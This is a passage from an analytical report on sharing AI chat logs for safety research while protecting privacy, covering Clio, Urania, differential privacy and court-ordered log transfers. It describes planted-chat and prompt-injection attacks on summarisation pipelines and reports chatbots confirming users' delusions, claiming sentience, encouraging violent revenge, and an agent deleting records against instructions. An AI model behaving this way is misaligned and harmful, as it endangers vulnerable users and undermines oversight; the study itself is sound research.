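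Anthropic's argument is convincing when the attacker is an outsider who wants one particular person's secret from one sampled study. It is weaker when the attacker knows the study's design and would settle for exposing any of thousands of users. In both cases, the protection comes mainly from sampling and keeping the window secret, because the minimum group size only determines how many chats the attacker has to plant.

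Other companies' systems may have the same weakness, although Annamalai and colleagues didn't attack them. OpenAI's system, for example, assigns each chat labels from fixed lists and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. Fixed labels prevent an injection from putting a patient's history into a description. But an attacker with 99 accounts could use each one to write a chat that gets the same rare combination of labels. If that combination appeared in the results, the attacker would know that at least one other user had a chat with those labels.

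### Defences that keep the minimum size

The red team linked one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum number of users substantially. A higher minimum would make active attacks harder but wouldn't stop them. With a minimum of 500, an attacker needs 499 planted chats instead of 49, but in the test with 100,000 chats, 1,000 planted chats joined the target's group about as often as 49 did. A higher minimum also deletes more real groups, including groups that show rare kinds of misuse.

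Counting verified people would help more than counting accounts. A company could count only users who had each shown an identity document or paid with a different card. Aoife's landlord probably couldn't find 49 accomplices, but an employer or a criminal group might. The company would have to collect more personal data, or leave unverified users out of the count and lose the groups that then fell below the minimum. Clio already requires a minimum number of accounts, but the copy that Annamalai and colleagues attacked counted only chats, so their results don't show how much the account minimum would hinder an attacker.

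Removing duplicates stops only careless attackers. Annamalai and colleagues swapped words for synonyms so that no two planted chats were identical, and every illness the attack extracted was still correct. A stricter filter could remove chats that mean the same thing in different words, but it would also remove real users' chats, because a good group is made up of such chats. If 60 real tenants ask for help with a letter about damp, the filter might leave only one of their chats. The company would do better to look for other signs of coordination, such as new accounts that all sent similar messages in the same hour.

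Annamalai and colleagues didn't test whether deleting every statement that is true of fewer than k users would stop the attack. Only one chat in the group of 50 mentions the target's illness, so this check would delete a statement about it. The attacker could respond by planting 49 chats for each of the 47 possible illnesses, 2,303 in all, and waiting to see which illness reached 50. That takes much more work, and it wouldn't work for a secret the attacker can't guess, such as a key. If a language model did the checking, it would also have to resist injections in planted chats that try to make it approve every statement.

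Sampling has a cost for researchers too. Denning proposed answering each question from a random sample of the matching records, and calculated the typical relative error of the resulting count as

√((1 − p) / (np))

where n is the number of matching records and p is the share sampled. If a company samples 1% of its log, the error is about 10% for a topic with 10,000 conversations and about 100% for one with 100. Common uses remain measurable, but the sample will contain about one conversation on the rarer topic, and often none.

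### Making the threshold uncertain

With a fixed threshold, a single chat can decide whether a group appears, and active attacks exploit this. *Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately* (Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2009) proposed a way to prevent this. Its method keeps only a limited number of queries from each user, adds random noise to the count of each query, and publishes the query only if the noisy count exceeds a threshold.

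Suppose the landlord plants enough copies of his query that one more, from Aoife, would bring the count exactly to the threshold. Without noise, the query would appear only if she had made it, so he would learn for certain whether she had. If the noise typically changes a count by about ten, the query appears 50% of the time if she made it and 45% if she didn't, so he learns little from whether it appears. Planting many more copies doesn't help him, because the query would then nearly always appear.

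This method satisfies a version of differential privacy that allows a small chance of failure. Its guarantee doesn't depend on what the rest of the log contains, so it holds even if the attacker wrote everything except the target's queries. Götz and colleagues proved that the strictest version of differential privacy, which allows no chance of failure, can't produce useful lists of common queries under realistic conditions. But in their experiments, a noisy threshold like this one was about as useful as k-anonymity for helping a search engine decide which parts of its index to keep in memory and suggest alternative queries.

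Annamalai and colleagues tested Urania, a differentially private system related to Clio that adds noise when it chooses the keywords for each group's description. They gave Urania the list of illnesses as its keywords, the worst case for the patient. The table shows how often the illnesses the attacker extracted were correct.

| System | Qwen | Gemma | LLaMA | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
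| Urania, ε = 50 | 100% | 71% | 58% | 65% |
| Urania, ε = 25 | 51% | 15% | 35% | 48% |

Urania sometimes puts a random illness in a description, so the attacker can't trust it. At ε = 25, about half or more of the extracted illnesses were wrong. The formal guarantee is practically meaningless at this setting, because it allows one conversation to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 72 billion. The noise disrupted this attack, but a better one might still succeed. A real guarantee would need a much smaller ε, and Urania's descriptions already lose a lot of useful detail at settings this weak. Urania also protects single conversations, not users, so someone who mentions the same illness in ten conversations gets weaker protection than someone who mentions it once.

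## What safety research can still be done on grouped logs?

Grouped logs can show how common a problem is, but rarely how it happens or which few users are the most serious cases. How much researchers lose depends on their question and on whether the company releases one averaged record per user or one summary per group.

| What the question needs | Averaged records | Group summaries |
|---|---|---|
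| Totals and trends | Good, for anything the company can count | Good, if enough users are involved |
| Differences between populations | Good for large populations | Good for large populations |
| The course of a conversation | Only if the company measures it before grouping | In outline |
| Exact wording | Lost | Almost all lost |
| Rare events | Diluted by other users | Deleted |

### Totals, trends and comparisons

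Averaging doesn't change a file's totals, and a company can count labelled conversations without showing anyone the text. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people.

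*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, documented ChatGPT's growth up to July 2025. According to Harvard's D3 research institute, automatic classifiers labelled about 1.1 million conversations for the study, and the researchers saw only the labels. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), Google's researchers used Urania to study what people ask the company's image generator to make, without viewing any images or chats.

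These totals depend on the classifier's accuracy, and rare problems are the hardest to count. Suppose 1 in 10,000 users is in crisis, and a classifier catches 99% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 99 people in crisis and about 1,000 who aren't. OpenAI warns of this effect and says that small changes in how it measures such rare events can change its figures a lot.

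Researchers who have the text can correct such errors. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the full logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model flagged 133 of their messages as expressing violent thoughts. Two researchers read all 133 and kept 82, but with only grouped data they would have had to report 133.

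Researchers can also still compare large populations after logs are grouped. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to search 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for those in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The potential for distortion was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development.

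Trends are easier to measure than to explain. Sharma and colleagues found that these conversations made up a growing share of the conversations users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. A shift toward riskier topics couldn't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. But they couldn't tell whether users had become more vulnerable, had become more willing to confide in Claude, or were different people. Following the same users over time would help separate these explanations, but long histories are the hardest records to group.

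### How a conversation unfolds

A group summary can describe how conversations develop if a model reads each one in full before grouping them. Sharma and colleagues studied 7,200 conversations in which Claude might have distorted a user's view of reality. They used Clio to reduce these to 132 descriptions, or about 55 conversations per description. Most of the descriptions showed escalation, in which users voiced a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and the users built a larger theory on that confirmation. When users asked for moral verdicts, the pattern mostly stayed the same throughout the conversation instead of escalating.

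This safety finding is useful but imprecise. Sharma and colleagues used the group descriptions and sizes to estimate how common escalation was. If escalation is in a group's description, all 55 of its conversations count, even if users escalated in only 35. The researchers also noticed that some summaries didn't match the conversations perfectly.

Moore and colleagues could study the order of individual messages in their 19 logs, which contained 391,562 messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Some users also carried a delusion from one conversation to the next. One asked the chatbot for a ritual text to preserve its personality, then pasted the text into many new conversations. Sharma and colleagues would have missed this, because privacy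 rules limited them to one conversation at a time.

An AI company could run Moore and colleagues' published software on its own logs and release average results for thousands of users. That would be better evidence about chatbots in general than data from 19 people who had come forward because of harm. But grouping works much better when researchers already know what to measure, and Moore and colleagues had to read the logs to find that out. They started with 53 kinds of message and revised the list over several rounds until 28 were left.

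Averages can also hide effects that depend on a combination of features. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) studied 84,000 donated conversations about money and health. When a chatbot's replies were short, users repeated themselves less if the vocabulary was more varied. This link weakened as replies got longer. Finding this pattern required the length, the vocabulary and the user's next message for each conversation. Averages over 50 conversations with replies of different lengths could easily blur it.

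### What the user and the model actually wrote

Research on exact wording needs the original text. One user in Moore and colleagues' study wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to. A summary might read "the assistant encouraged violent thoughts", which records the failure, but researchers couldn't use it to test other models.

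Jailbreaks are a second difficulty, because people can learn how to use one even from a summary. In its spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic redacted the group descriptions that explained how users had got around its safeguards, so the researchers could learn what people had attempted but not the methods that worked. Redactions and removals affected 1.8% to 3.3% of the groups in each study.

### Behaviour that only a few people share

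Suppose 1 in 100,000 users asks for help with making a dangerous pathogen, which is ten people in a log of a million users. If each group must contain at least 50 users (k = 50), these ten are too few to form their own. A company that publishes summaries has to leave them out or use a broader description that covers more users, and one that publishes averaged records has to average theirs with those of at least 40 other users.

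If each of the ten made 30 such requests in a month and the 40 others made none, the release would show 50 users with six requests each. The total of 300 is correct, but ten persistent users now look like 50 occasional ones. The group's average age and number of sessions also mostly describe the other 40 users.

This is the favourable case, because it assumes the ten users are similar enough to be grouped together. If they are in ten different groups, 500 users will appear to have made 0.6 requests each. The company could instead keep exact request counts and average only the quasi-identifiers. Researchers would then see ten users with 30 requests each, but they couldn't tell what kind of person makes such requests, because the rest of each row would still describe the group.

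For group summaries, the smallest share of users whose behaviour can appear under its own heading is

p = k / (rn)

where n is the number of users in the sample and r is the share of the affected users that the company's method puts in the same group. The table assumes a perfect method, with r = 1.

| Users in the sample | k = 50 | k = 200 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 250 |
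| 1 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

If the method splits the affected users evenly between two groups, r is 0.5 and the behaviour has to be twice as common to appear.

Real studies come close to these limits. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting reality in 0.076% of conversations. A sample of 250,000, the size Anthropic gave each team in the pilot, would contain about 190 such conversations. They could form their own group at k = 50 but not at k = 200, even if each came from a different user. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a stated goal of at least 1,000 users in every Clio group. Anthropic's plan to raise its minimum would therefore remove some of the behaviour that its own researchers consider most serious.

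The share of users sampled affects how rare a behaviour researchers can see as much as k does. If a company with 100 million users groups a random 1% of them, a behaviour has to be 100 times as common to appear as it would if the company grouped everyone. But random sampling is one of the best defences against planted chats.

Comparisons need even more people. To follow one behaviour month by month in 20 countries for six months, researchers need 120 separate counts. At k = 50, each count must cover at least 50 cases, so they need at least 6,000 cases in total, even if the cases are spread evenly.

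Losing a rate that rests on ten people is not much of a concern, because small counts are unreliable anyway. A count of 50 from a random sample typically has an error of about 14%, and smaller counts have larger percentage errors. But some safety questions aren't about rates. If an agent disobeys its instructions and deletes a company's records, one well-documented case is worth studying. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

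### Who disappears first

A minimum group size first removes people with unusual languages, illnesses or uses, who may be at greater risk than the users who remain. Suppose a log contains 500,000 English speakers, of whom 1% (5,000 people) talk about self-harm, and 2,000 speakers of a smaller language, of whom 2% (40 people) do. With a minimum group size of 50 (k = 50), those 40 people don't appear. If the company merges the two languages, the combined rate is 1.004%, which hides the higher rate among speakers of the smaller language.

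Similarly, if a rare disease affects 1 in 20,000 people, a million users will include about 50 patients. A researcher could find out whether the assistant gives these patients dangerous advice only if all 50 asked about the disease and the company's method put them all in the same group. The 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study are too few to form a group of 50, although their logs show some of the worst known outcomes, including one person's death by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

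Published usage data already leaves out some countries and merges others into regions. Microsoft's *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) combined countries with little traffic or very small populations, and reports a single East Africa figure for Burundi, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) ranks countries by Claude use relative to working-age population, but includes only those with at least 200 observations in its sample. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) tried to use such figures for 141 countries, but had complete data for only 114 from Anthropic, 106 from Microsoft and 88 from OpenAI.

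Privacy isn't the only reason for these gaps. Microsoft set its limits to make the estimates reliable, and some countries were missing from the comparison because other data was unavailable. The effect on research is the same whatever the reason. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT was growing faster in lower-income countries, so usage may be changing the most in some of the places with the least data.

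The same people also have the most to lose from a leak. *CanaryBench* (2026), a test of whether group summaries reveal private details, warns that leaks are especially dangerous for vulnerable people and that fear of leaks could deter them from asking for help. It also warns that overly strict limits make safety monitoring harder. A company can partly avoid this trade-off by sampling small communities more heavily. For example, it might study 1 in 100 English speakers but everyone who writes in Irish. This helps if the full log has enough Irish speakers, but they lose the protection of possibly being left out of the sample.

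### What grouped data has already revealed

The strongest evidence for grouping comes from misuse that is visible only in groups, such as the networks of automated accounts that Anthropic found with Clio. In one network that Tamkin and colleagues describe, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Anthropic also used Clio to find accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Because Clio compares meanings, it found some networks that a search for matching text would have missed.

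However, Anthropic made these discoveries with the minimum group sizes switched off, so they don't show what an outsider could find in a protected release. A large network would probably have met a minimum based on the number of accounts anyway. But if a company counted verified people instead, which would make planted chats harder to use, it would delete a network of 500 accounts run by one person from the release.

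Anthropic also used Clio to find mistakes in its safety filters. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with how often the filters had flagged its conversations. The filters wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV and Dungeons & Dragons players who listed their characters' combat statistics. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Anthropic ran this analysis without minimum group sizes too, but mistakes this common should still be visible with them.

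In the pilot, outside researchers worked only with groups that met the minimums. The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Anthropic reports that METR found, in early results, that newer models save programmers considerably more time than older ones. This matters for safety because METR wants to know how much AI is speeding up AI research.

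Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. This may be the most important finding for how companies train their models, because training a model to please its users could make the problem worse. The researchers needed only labels and ratings to discover this, so the conversations could stay private.

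### Could a company hide embarrassing results?

A company that chooses both k and the topics can hide a problem without falsifying anything. Suppose 190 users report that the assistant encouraged a delusion. At k = 200, their group is too small and would be left out of the shared data. At k = 50, the company could split the reports into religious, romantic, scientific and political delusions, with fewer than 50 users each, and all four groups would be left out. It could also merge them into "health and wellbeing", where they would be a tiny part of a harmless-looking group. The company could plausibly justify each choice on grounds of privacy or clarity.

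The size of a reported problem also depends on whether the company counts users or messages. OpenAI reported possible psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages. It published both figures, but a company that wanted to play down the problem could publish only the smaller one. Raicu quotes Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, as saying that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

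Anthropic's record is better than this suggests. It published Sharma and colleagues' unflattering results, and its contracts with the pilot's researchers let it object only on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidential information or accuracy. It also released the exact outputs the researchers had received. But its staff had the final say on what to share. They removed all the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because they suspected the question's wording had produced misleading groups. They may well have been right, but the Oxford team couldn't read the conversations to check.

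Grouped results can also make a company look worse than it is. Clio's instructions slightly favour descriptions that state harmful behaviour clearly. Anthropic found that if it asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. Outside researchers therefore have to check whether the results overstate harm as well as whether they understate it.

The simplest safeguard is for researchers and the company to agree on k, the sample and the questions before anyone sees the results. The company could then publish the main findings at several values of k, and the share of users it deleted at each. Readers should know if a problem visible at k = 50 disappears at k = 60. Researchers can sometimes work out the missing share themselves. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the missing one must be high.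 This slightly weakens privacy but makes a deletion harder to conceal.

An outside auditor could also test the system with invented conversations. Tamkin and colleagues gave Clio 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. The auditor could write a similar set, add known numbers of rare harms in several languages, and have the company process it with its usual settings. This test would expose no real user and would show which harms the settings delete, but not whether the company had chosen a fair sample of real conversations.

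Checking the sample requires logs that didn't come from the company. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its title with Chatterji and colleagues' study, collected complete histories from paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Researchers could use donations like these to check a company's figures for common uses, including in countries where the company has little data. Rare harms are much harder to check. Wang and colleagues drew on the histories of 2,626 users, and at OpenAI's rate only about two of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Finding 25 such people, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%, would take around 36,000 donors, and people in a crisis may be less willing than others to share their chats.

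## Do other ways of sharing logs protect users better?

Instead of grouping its users, a company can publish statistics with random noise added, train a model to write artificial conversations, share chats that users donate, or keep the logs and supervise researchers who work on them. Most of these methods protect users better than microaggregation against some attacks, but they either give researchers less information or depend on people keeping their promises.

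### What differential privacy guarantees

K-anonymity is a property of a released file. Differential privacy is a property of the program that produces the release. Take two logs, D and D′, that differ only in Aoife's data. A randomised program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of possible outputs, and for every other pair of logs that differ in one user's data.

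The first number, ε, limits how much a reader can learn from Aoife's own data. Suppose her landlord thinks there is a 10% chance that she has complained about him to the assistant. If δ is negligible, her data can raise his estimate to at most 11% when ε = 0.1, 23% when ε = 1 and 94% when ε = 5.

The second number, δ, limits the chance of outright failure. An output that would be impossible without Aoife's data, such as a quotation from her letter, can appear with a probability of at most δ. Korolova and colleagues suggest comparing δ with one divided by the number of users, because a larger δ could mean that the release exposes at least one person.

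The same rule restricts what researchers can learn about rare behaviour. If an output would be impossible without the data of m particular users, its probability is at most

δ × (e^(mε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

If ten users in a log of a million asked for help with a dangerous pathogen, differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 1 in 10 million allows at most a 0.13% chance that a release reveals something only they did. The limit doesn't reach 100% until there are 17 such users. Better software can't raise this limit, because any program that reliably reported the ten users' requests would break the privacy guarantee.

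Outside knowledge and planted chats don't weaken the guarantee, because it holds for every possible log.

Repeated releases weaken the guarantee of differential privacy by an amount the company can calculate. The ε and δ values of successive releases each add up. A company that published every quarter for three years at ε = 1 would reach a total ε of 12, which lets one user's data change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 163,000. To keep the total at 1, it would have to add 12 times as much noise to each release. A tighter calculation gives a lower total when there are many releases with a small ε. For example, a hundred releases at ε = 0.1 add up to 10, but the company can prove a total of about 6.3 if it accepts an extra one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails.

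Differential privacy leaves attacks on uniform groups mostly open, as the example of H and the flatmate showed.

### How Urania summarises conversations

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, applied differential privacy to the kind of summaries that Clio produces. Their system, which they built at Google, works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, and Urania converts the summary into an embedding.
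2. A noisy version of k-means chooses the centres of the clusters. Each conversation then joins the cluster with the nearest centre, but Urania doesn't release these assignments.
3. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that then appear too small. In each remaining cluster, a language model reads a sample of conversations and picks up to five keywords for each one from a list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent.
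4. A language model writes a description of the cluster from those keywords alone.

In Clio, the model that writes the description reads the first model's summaries of the conversations, and the summary of a planted chat can still contain instructions from that chat. Urania's last model receives only differentially private keywords. Further processing of a differentially private result can't weaken its guarantee, so the company doesn't have to rely on this model to protect users' private information.

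Knop and Liu (2025) conclude in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that the model can't reveal sensitive data, even after a prompt injection. That conclusion is too strong, because the protection depends on ε. Annamalai and colleagues extracted some illnesses from Urania at weak privacy settings, using a keyword list that named those illnesses.

Urania's total ε is the sum of separate values for the noise in the clustering, the cluster sizes and the keyword counts. In the main experiments, making the keyword list from private conversations added another 1. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public set of chatbot conversations. They compared its output with that of a simplified copy of Clio that added no noise, and checked how many of the copy's topics Urania recovered.

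| Total ε | Largest factor by which one conversation can change a probability | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | Unlimited | 91% |
| 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| 8 | 3,000 | 27% |
| 5 | 150 | 8% |

Liu and colleagues call the last setting "high privacy", although a factor of 150 is still a weak guarantee. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest, mainly because the clustering step found fewer centres as noise increased and put some of them where there were no conversations. Between the two weakest settings, Urania lost only 11% of its summaries but 36% of its topic coverage, so it may have been dropping certain kinds of conversation altogether, though Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which. This is a serious gap for safety research because the missing topics could be the ones that matter.

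Language models that compared the two systems' summaries preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, but they were mostly choosing between two poor summaries. When a model scored each summary separately from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, in which Google applied Urania to real image requests, cites the preference as evidence of quality.

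Knop and Liu also report an attack that tried to detect whether a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. It scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the version without noise, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They regard this as evidence that Urania protects users significantly better. However, the attack did little better than guessing even without the noise, so it can't show much about how well Urania protects users.

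Researchers also lose information about how attributes are related. According to *SHIP* (2026), which compares five differentially private methods including Urania, existing systems mostly release noisy counts for one attribute at a time. A researcher could learn how many chats concern self-harm and how many take place after midnight, but not how many do both.

### One conversation or one user

Urania protects each conversation separately, so a user's total ε grows with each one. For the man in Ennis with five conversations about his ex-wife's messages, the total is 25 even at Urania's strongest tested setting, which makes the guarantee practically meaningless. Liu and colleagues list protection for whole users as an open problem.

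Korolova and colleagues had protected whole users in 2009, with their noisy threshold for publishing search queries. If the method keeps d queries from each user and the threshold K is well above d, the guarantee for choosing the queries is

ε = d/b and δ = (d/2) × e^((d − K)/b)

where b is the typical size of the noise. The formulas show what it costs to protect more of each person's activity. With ε = 1 and δ = 1 in 10 million, the threshold is about 16 if each user contributes one query, and about 388 if each contributes 20. The average person made about 34 queries a month, according to a study that Korolova and colleagues cite, so even the higher threshold would cover less than a month of searching.

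They also published noisy counts of how often people made each query and clicked each of its top ten results, which used up more ε. The published data was good enough to suggest advertising keywords and to study what people fear. It contained no sessions or histories, so nobody could use it to see what a person did after a search failed.

Korolova and colleagues warn against relying on random sampling alone. Sampling protects the people it leaves out, but most people's searches are distinctive, so anyone in the sample remains exposed. Anthropic samples conversations to defend against planted chats, and it avoids this problem only because it doesn't publish the sampled conversations.

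### Averaging first to need less noise

Microaggregation can reduce the random noise that differential privacy has to add, because each person affects a group's average less than their own record. Suppose a company counts at most 100 sessions a week per user. Changing one user's record can change that user's count by up to 100, but it can change the average of a group of 50 by at most 2. The noise must be proportional to the largest possible change, so averaging k records can cut it by up to a factor of k.

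Soria-Comas, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, who developed this idea in 2014, showed that the saving depends on a stable grouping. MDAV's grouping is unstable because it begins with the user farthest from the average. One new user with extreme habits can therefore change who is in every group, and so every group's average.

They therefore put users in an order that doesn't depend on who else is in the data, for example by distance from a fixed reference point, and cut the list into runs of k. If one user's record then changes, each group swaps at most one member. But this can happen in all n/k groups at once, so the largest total change is

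(n/k) × (Δ/k) = nΔ/k²

where n is the number of users and Δ is the largest change in one record. This is an improvement on Δ only if k is greater than √n. In a log of a million users, groups of 1,000 save nothing, while groups of 10,000 cut the noise by a factor of 100.

The fixed order also makes the groups worse. If the reference point is zero on both attributes, a user with 40 sessions and 5% of messages after midnight is as far from it as a user with 5 sessions and 40% after midnight. The two could end up in the same group even though they have little in common.

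Alternatively, the company could fix the groups in advance by public facts such as country and subscription plan. Each user would affect only one average, and the company would get the full saving, but the averages would describe countries and plans rather than kinds of behaviour. Both versions work only for numbers, so the text of the conversations needs other protection.

### Artificial conversations

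A company could also train a language model on its logs and release conversations that the model writes. Without further protection, the model may memorise unusual passages and repeat them, so an artificial chat could contain the landlord's email word for word. To prevent this, the company can limit how much each user's chats change the model at every training step and add noise to each change. The resulting guarantee covers any number of conversations the model writes, for the same reason that Urania's descriptions are safe.

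Researchers would receive readable conversations with the turns in order, which averages and keywords don't provide, but none of these conversations took place. If the assistant in one of them falsely reports that it has booked a train, researchers can't tell whether the real assistant does this or the model that generated the conversation invented it. The limit on rare events applies here too, so with a small ε the model can't reliably reproduce a failure that only ten users encountered.

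Artificial chats are most useful for preparing a study. Researchers can use them to write and test their analysis programs before anyone runs those programs on real logs.

### Conversations that users donate

Donated chats give researchers the full text and often a person's whole history, and the AI company has no say in what they study. Wang and colleagues studied chats from 2,626 Americans, who had made about 420 requests each over four months. A data firm, Measure Protocol, recruited and paid the donors, who chose whether to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories. The researchers received the chats without direct identifiers, limited access to their own team and published only aggregate results.

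Consent makes this sharing fairer, but it doesn't make the text harder to trace. A leaked donation exposes its donor to anyone who recognises the details, as the journalists in WildChat found. Donors also can't consent for the other people in their logs. If Aoife donated her week of logs, she would also share her landlord's email and address.

Planted records are less dangerous in donated logs than in a grouped release. Fake chats can distort a study's results, but they don't expose other donors, because no donor's protection depends on the others. The main drawback is that people who misuse an assistant have little reason to donate the evidence, so researchers learn more from donations about ordinary use and harm to users than about misuse.

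### Bringing researchers to the data

Controlled access keeps the real logs with the data holder. In a clean room, approved researchers work on a computer the holder controls. They can read records but not copy them, and staff check every table before releasing it. A regulator can already require such an environment under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. A clean room would let a researcher follow Aoife's exchange about the locked phone turn by turn, including the assistant's reversal.

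OpenSAFELY, a platform that opened in 2020, lets health researchers analyze the family-doctor records of tens of millions of people in England without seeing any individual record. A researcher writes an analysis program and tests it on dummy records. The platform then runs the program on the real records inside the systems that already store them. Trained staff check the results for details about individuals before releasing them. OpenSAFELY also publishes the programs and a record of when they ran, so outsiders can see what researchers did with the data.

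An AI company could do the same with chats. A team could submit a classifier that detects when an assistant encourages a delusion, and the company could run it on millions of conversations and return only the counts. Anthropic's pilot was similar, but partners chose questions for Anthropic's own tool instead of submitting programs.

The health model has two weaknesses when the records are conversations. First, a researcher who has never seen real chats may not know what to look for, as Moore and colleagues showed when they repeatedly revised their categories. Developing the classifier on donated chats would partly solve this. Second, an AI company that runs a study of its own assistant has a conflict of interest, whereas the firms that store patients' records usually have no stake in whether a drug works. An independent operator or an audit with invented conversations would reduce this conflict.

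Controlled access also needs protection against the four attacks, because researchers take results away with them. Staff who check each table separately will miss what someone could learn by subtracting one table from another, so the company also has to track what it has released, and add noise or refuse requests when the combined results would reveal too much.

### Two transfers of real ChatGPT logs

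Contracts and redaction are the main defences when outsiders handle the conversations themselves. Two recent transfers show how well they work.

The first arose from the copyright lawsuits that the New York Times and others brought against OpenAI. The news publishers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They asked for 120 million chat logs and settled for 20 million, which OpenAI offered to strip of identifying information, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI later objected to handing over the whole sample. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million logs in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). A district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become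 Evidence* (2026).

In a December 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) explained that its redaction removes names, contact details and identifying numbers. It isn't designed to remove private facts that don't directly identify anyone, such as medical details, finances or confidential source code. Judge Wang had also relied on a protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with evidence. OpenAI replied that such an order doesn't undo the initial disclosure of the chats to the other side's lawyers and experts.

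OpenAI had an interest in withholding evidence, but its description of redaction agrees with the test results for anonymisation tools. OpenAI also proposed a less intrusive alternative. The parties would search the sample for passages from the publishers' articles, and OpenAI would hand over the conversations that matched. Classifiers would describe the rest without anyone reading them. The publishers' own estimates were that 0.001% to 0.006% of chats would match, or about 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

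Redaction then drew the opposite complaint. *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that on 15 January 2026 Judge Wang called the amount OpenAI had removed from the logs "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work with a lighter touch. Both complaints can be fair, because a tool can delete thousands of harmless names and numbers and still leave in a paragraph about someone's illness. The dispute continued in July, when the publishers asked for sanctions and alleged that OpenAI "chose obstruction" over releasing datasets and logs, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (ABC News, 2026).

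Grouped records couldn't have replaced the matching conversations, because the publishers needed the exact words. The case also shows a limit of controlled access. A company can choose which researchers see its logs, but as long as it keeps them, a court can order it to give them to someone else. Deleting the logs sooner is the only sure protection, but it would also end research on them.

OpenAI made the second transfer by choice. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the company was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate the replies. The work was partly meant to make the chatbot flatter users less. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but it admitted that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses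 human review to improve its models.

Cox based the report on leaked internal documents and real prompts that his outlet had seen. Some users' words had therefore passed from OpenAI to its reviewers and then to a journalist. This leak served a public purpose, but a reviewer with worse motives could also have leaked users' prompts.

Users also seem not to have expected people to read their chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two users allege that OpenAI misled them about their privacy. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) cites the European ruling that the company collecting the data must tell users who will receive it.

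If OpenAI considers redaction and contracts sufficient for the hundreds of people who improve its product through the review programme, it can hardly call them insufficient for a few vetted safety researchers in a clean room. The researchers would probably be the smaller risk, because there would be fewer of them and they couldn't take copies away, though Aoife might reasonably object to both groups.

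### Grouping inside controlled access

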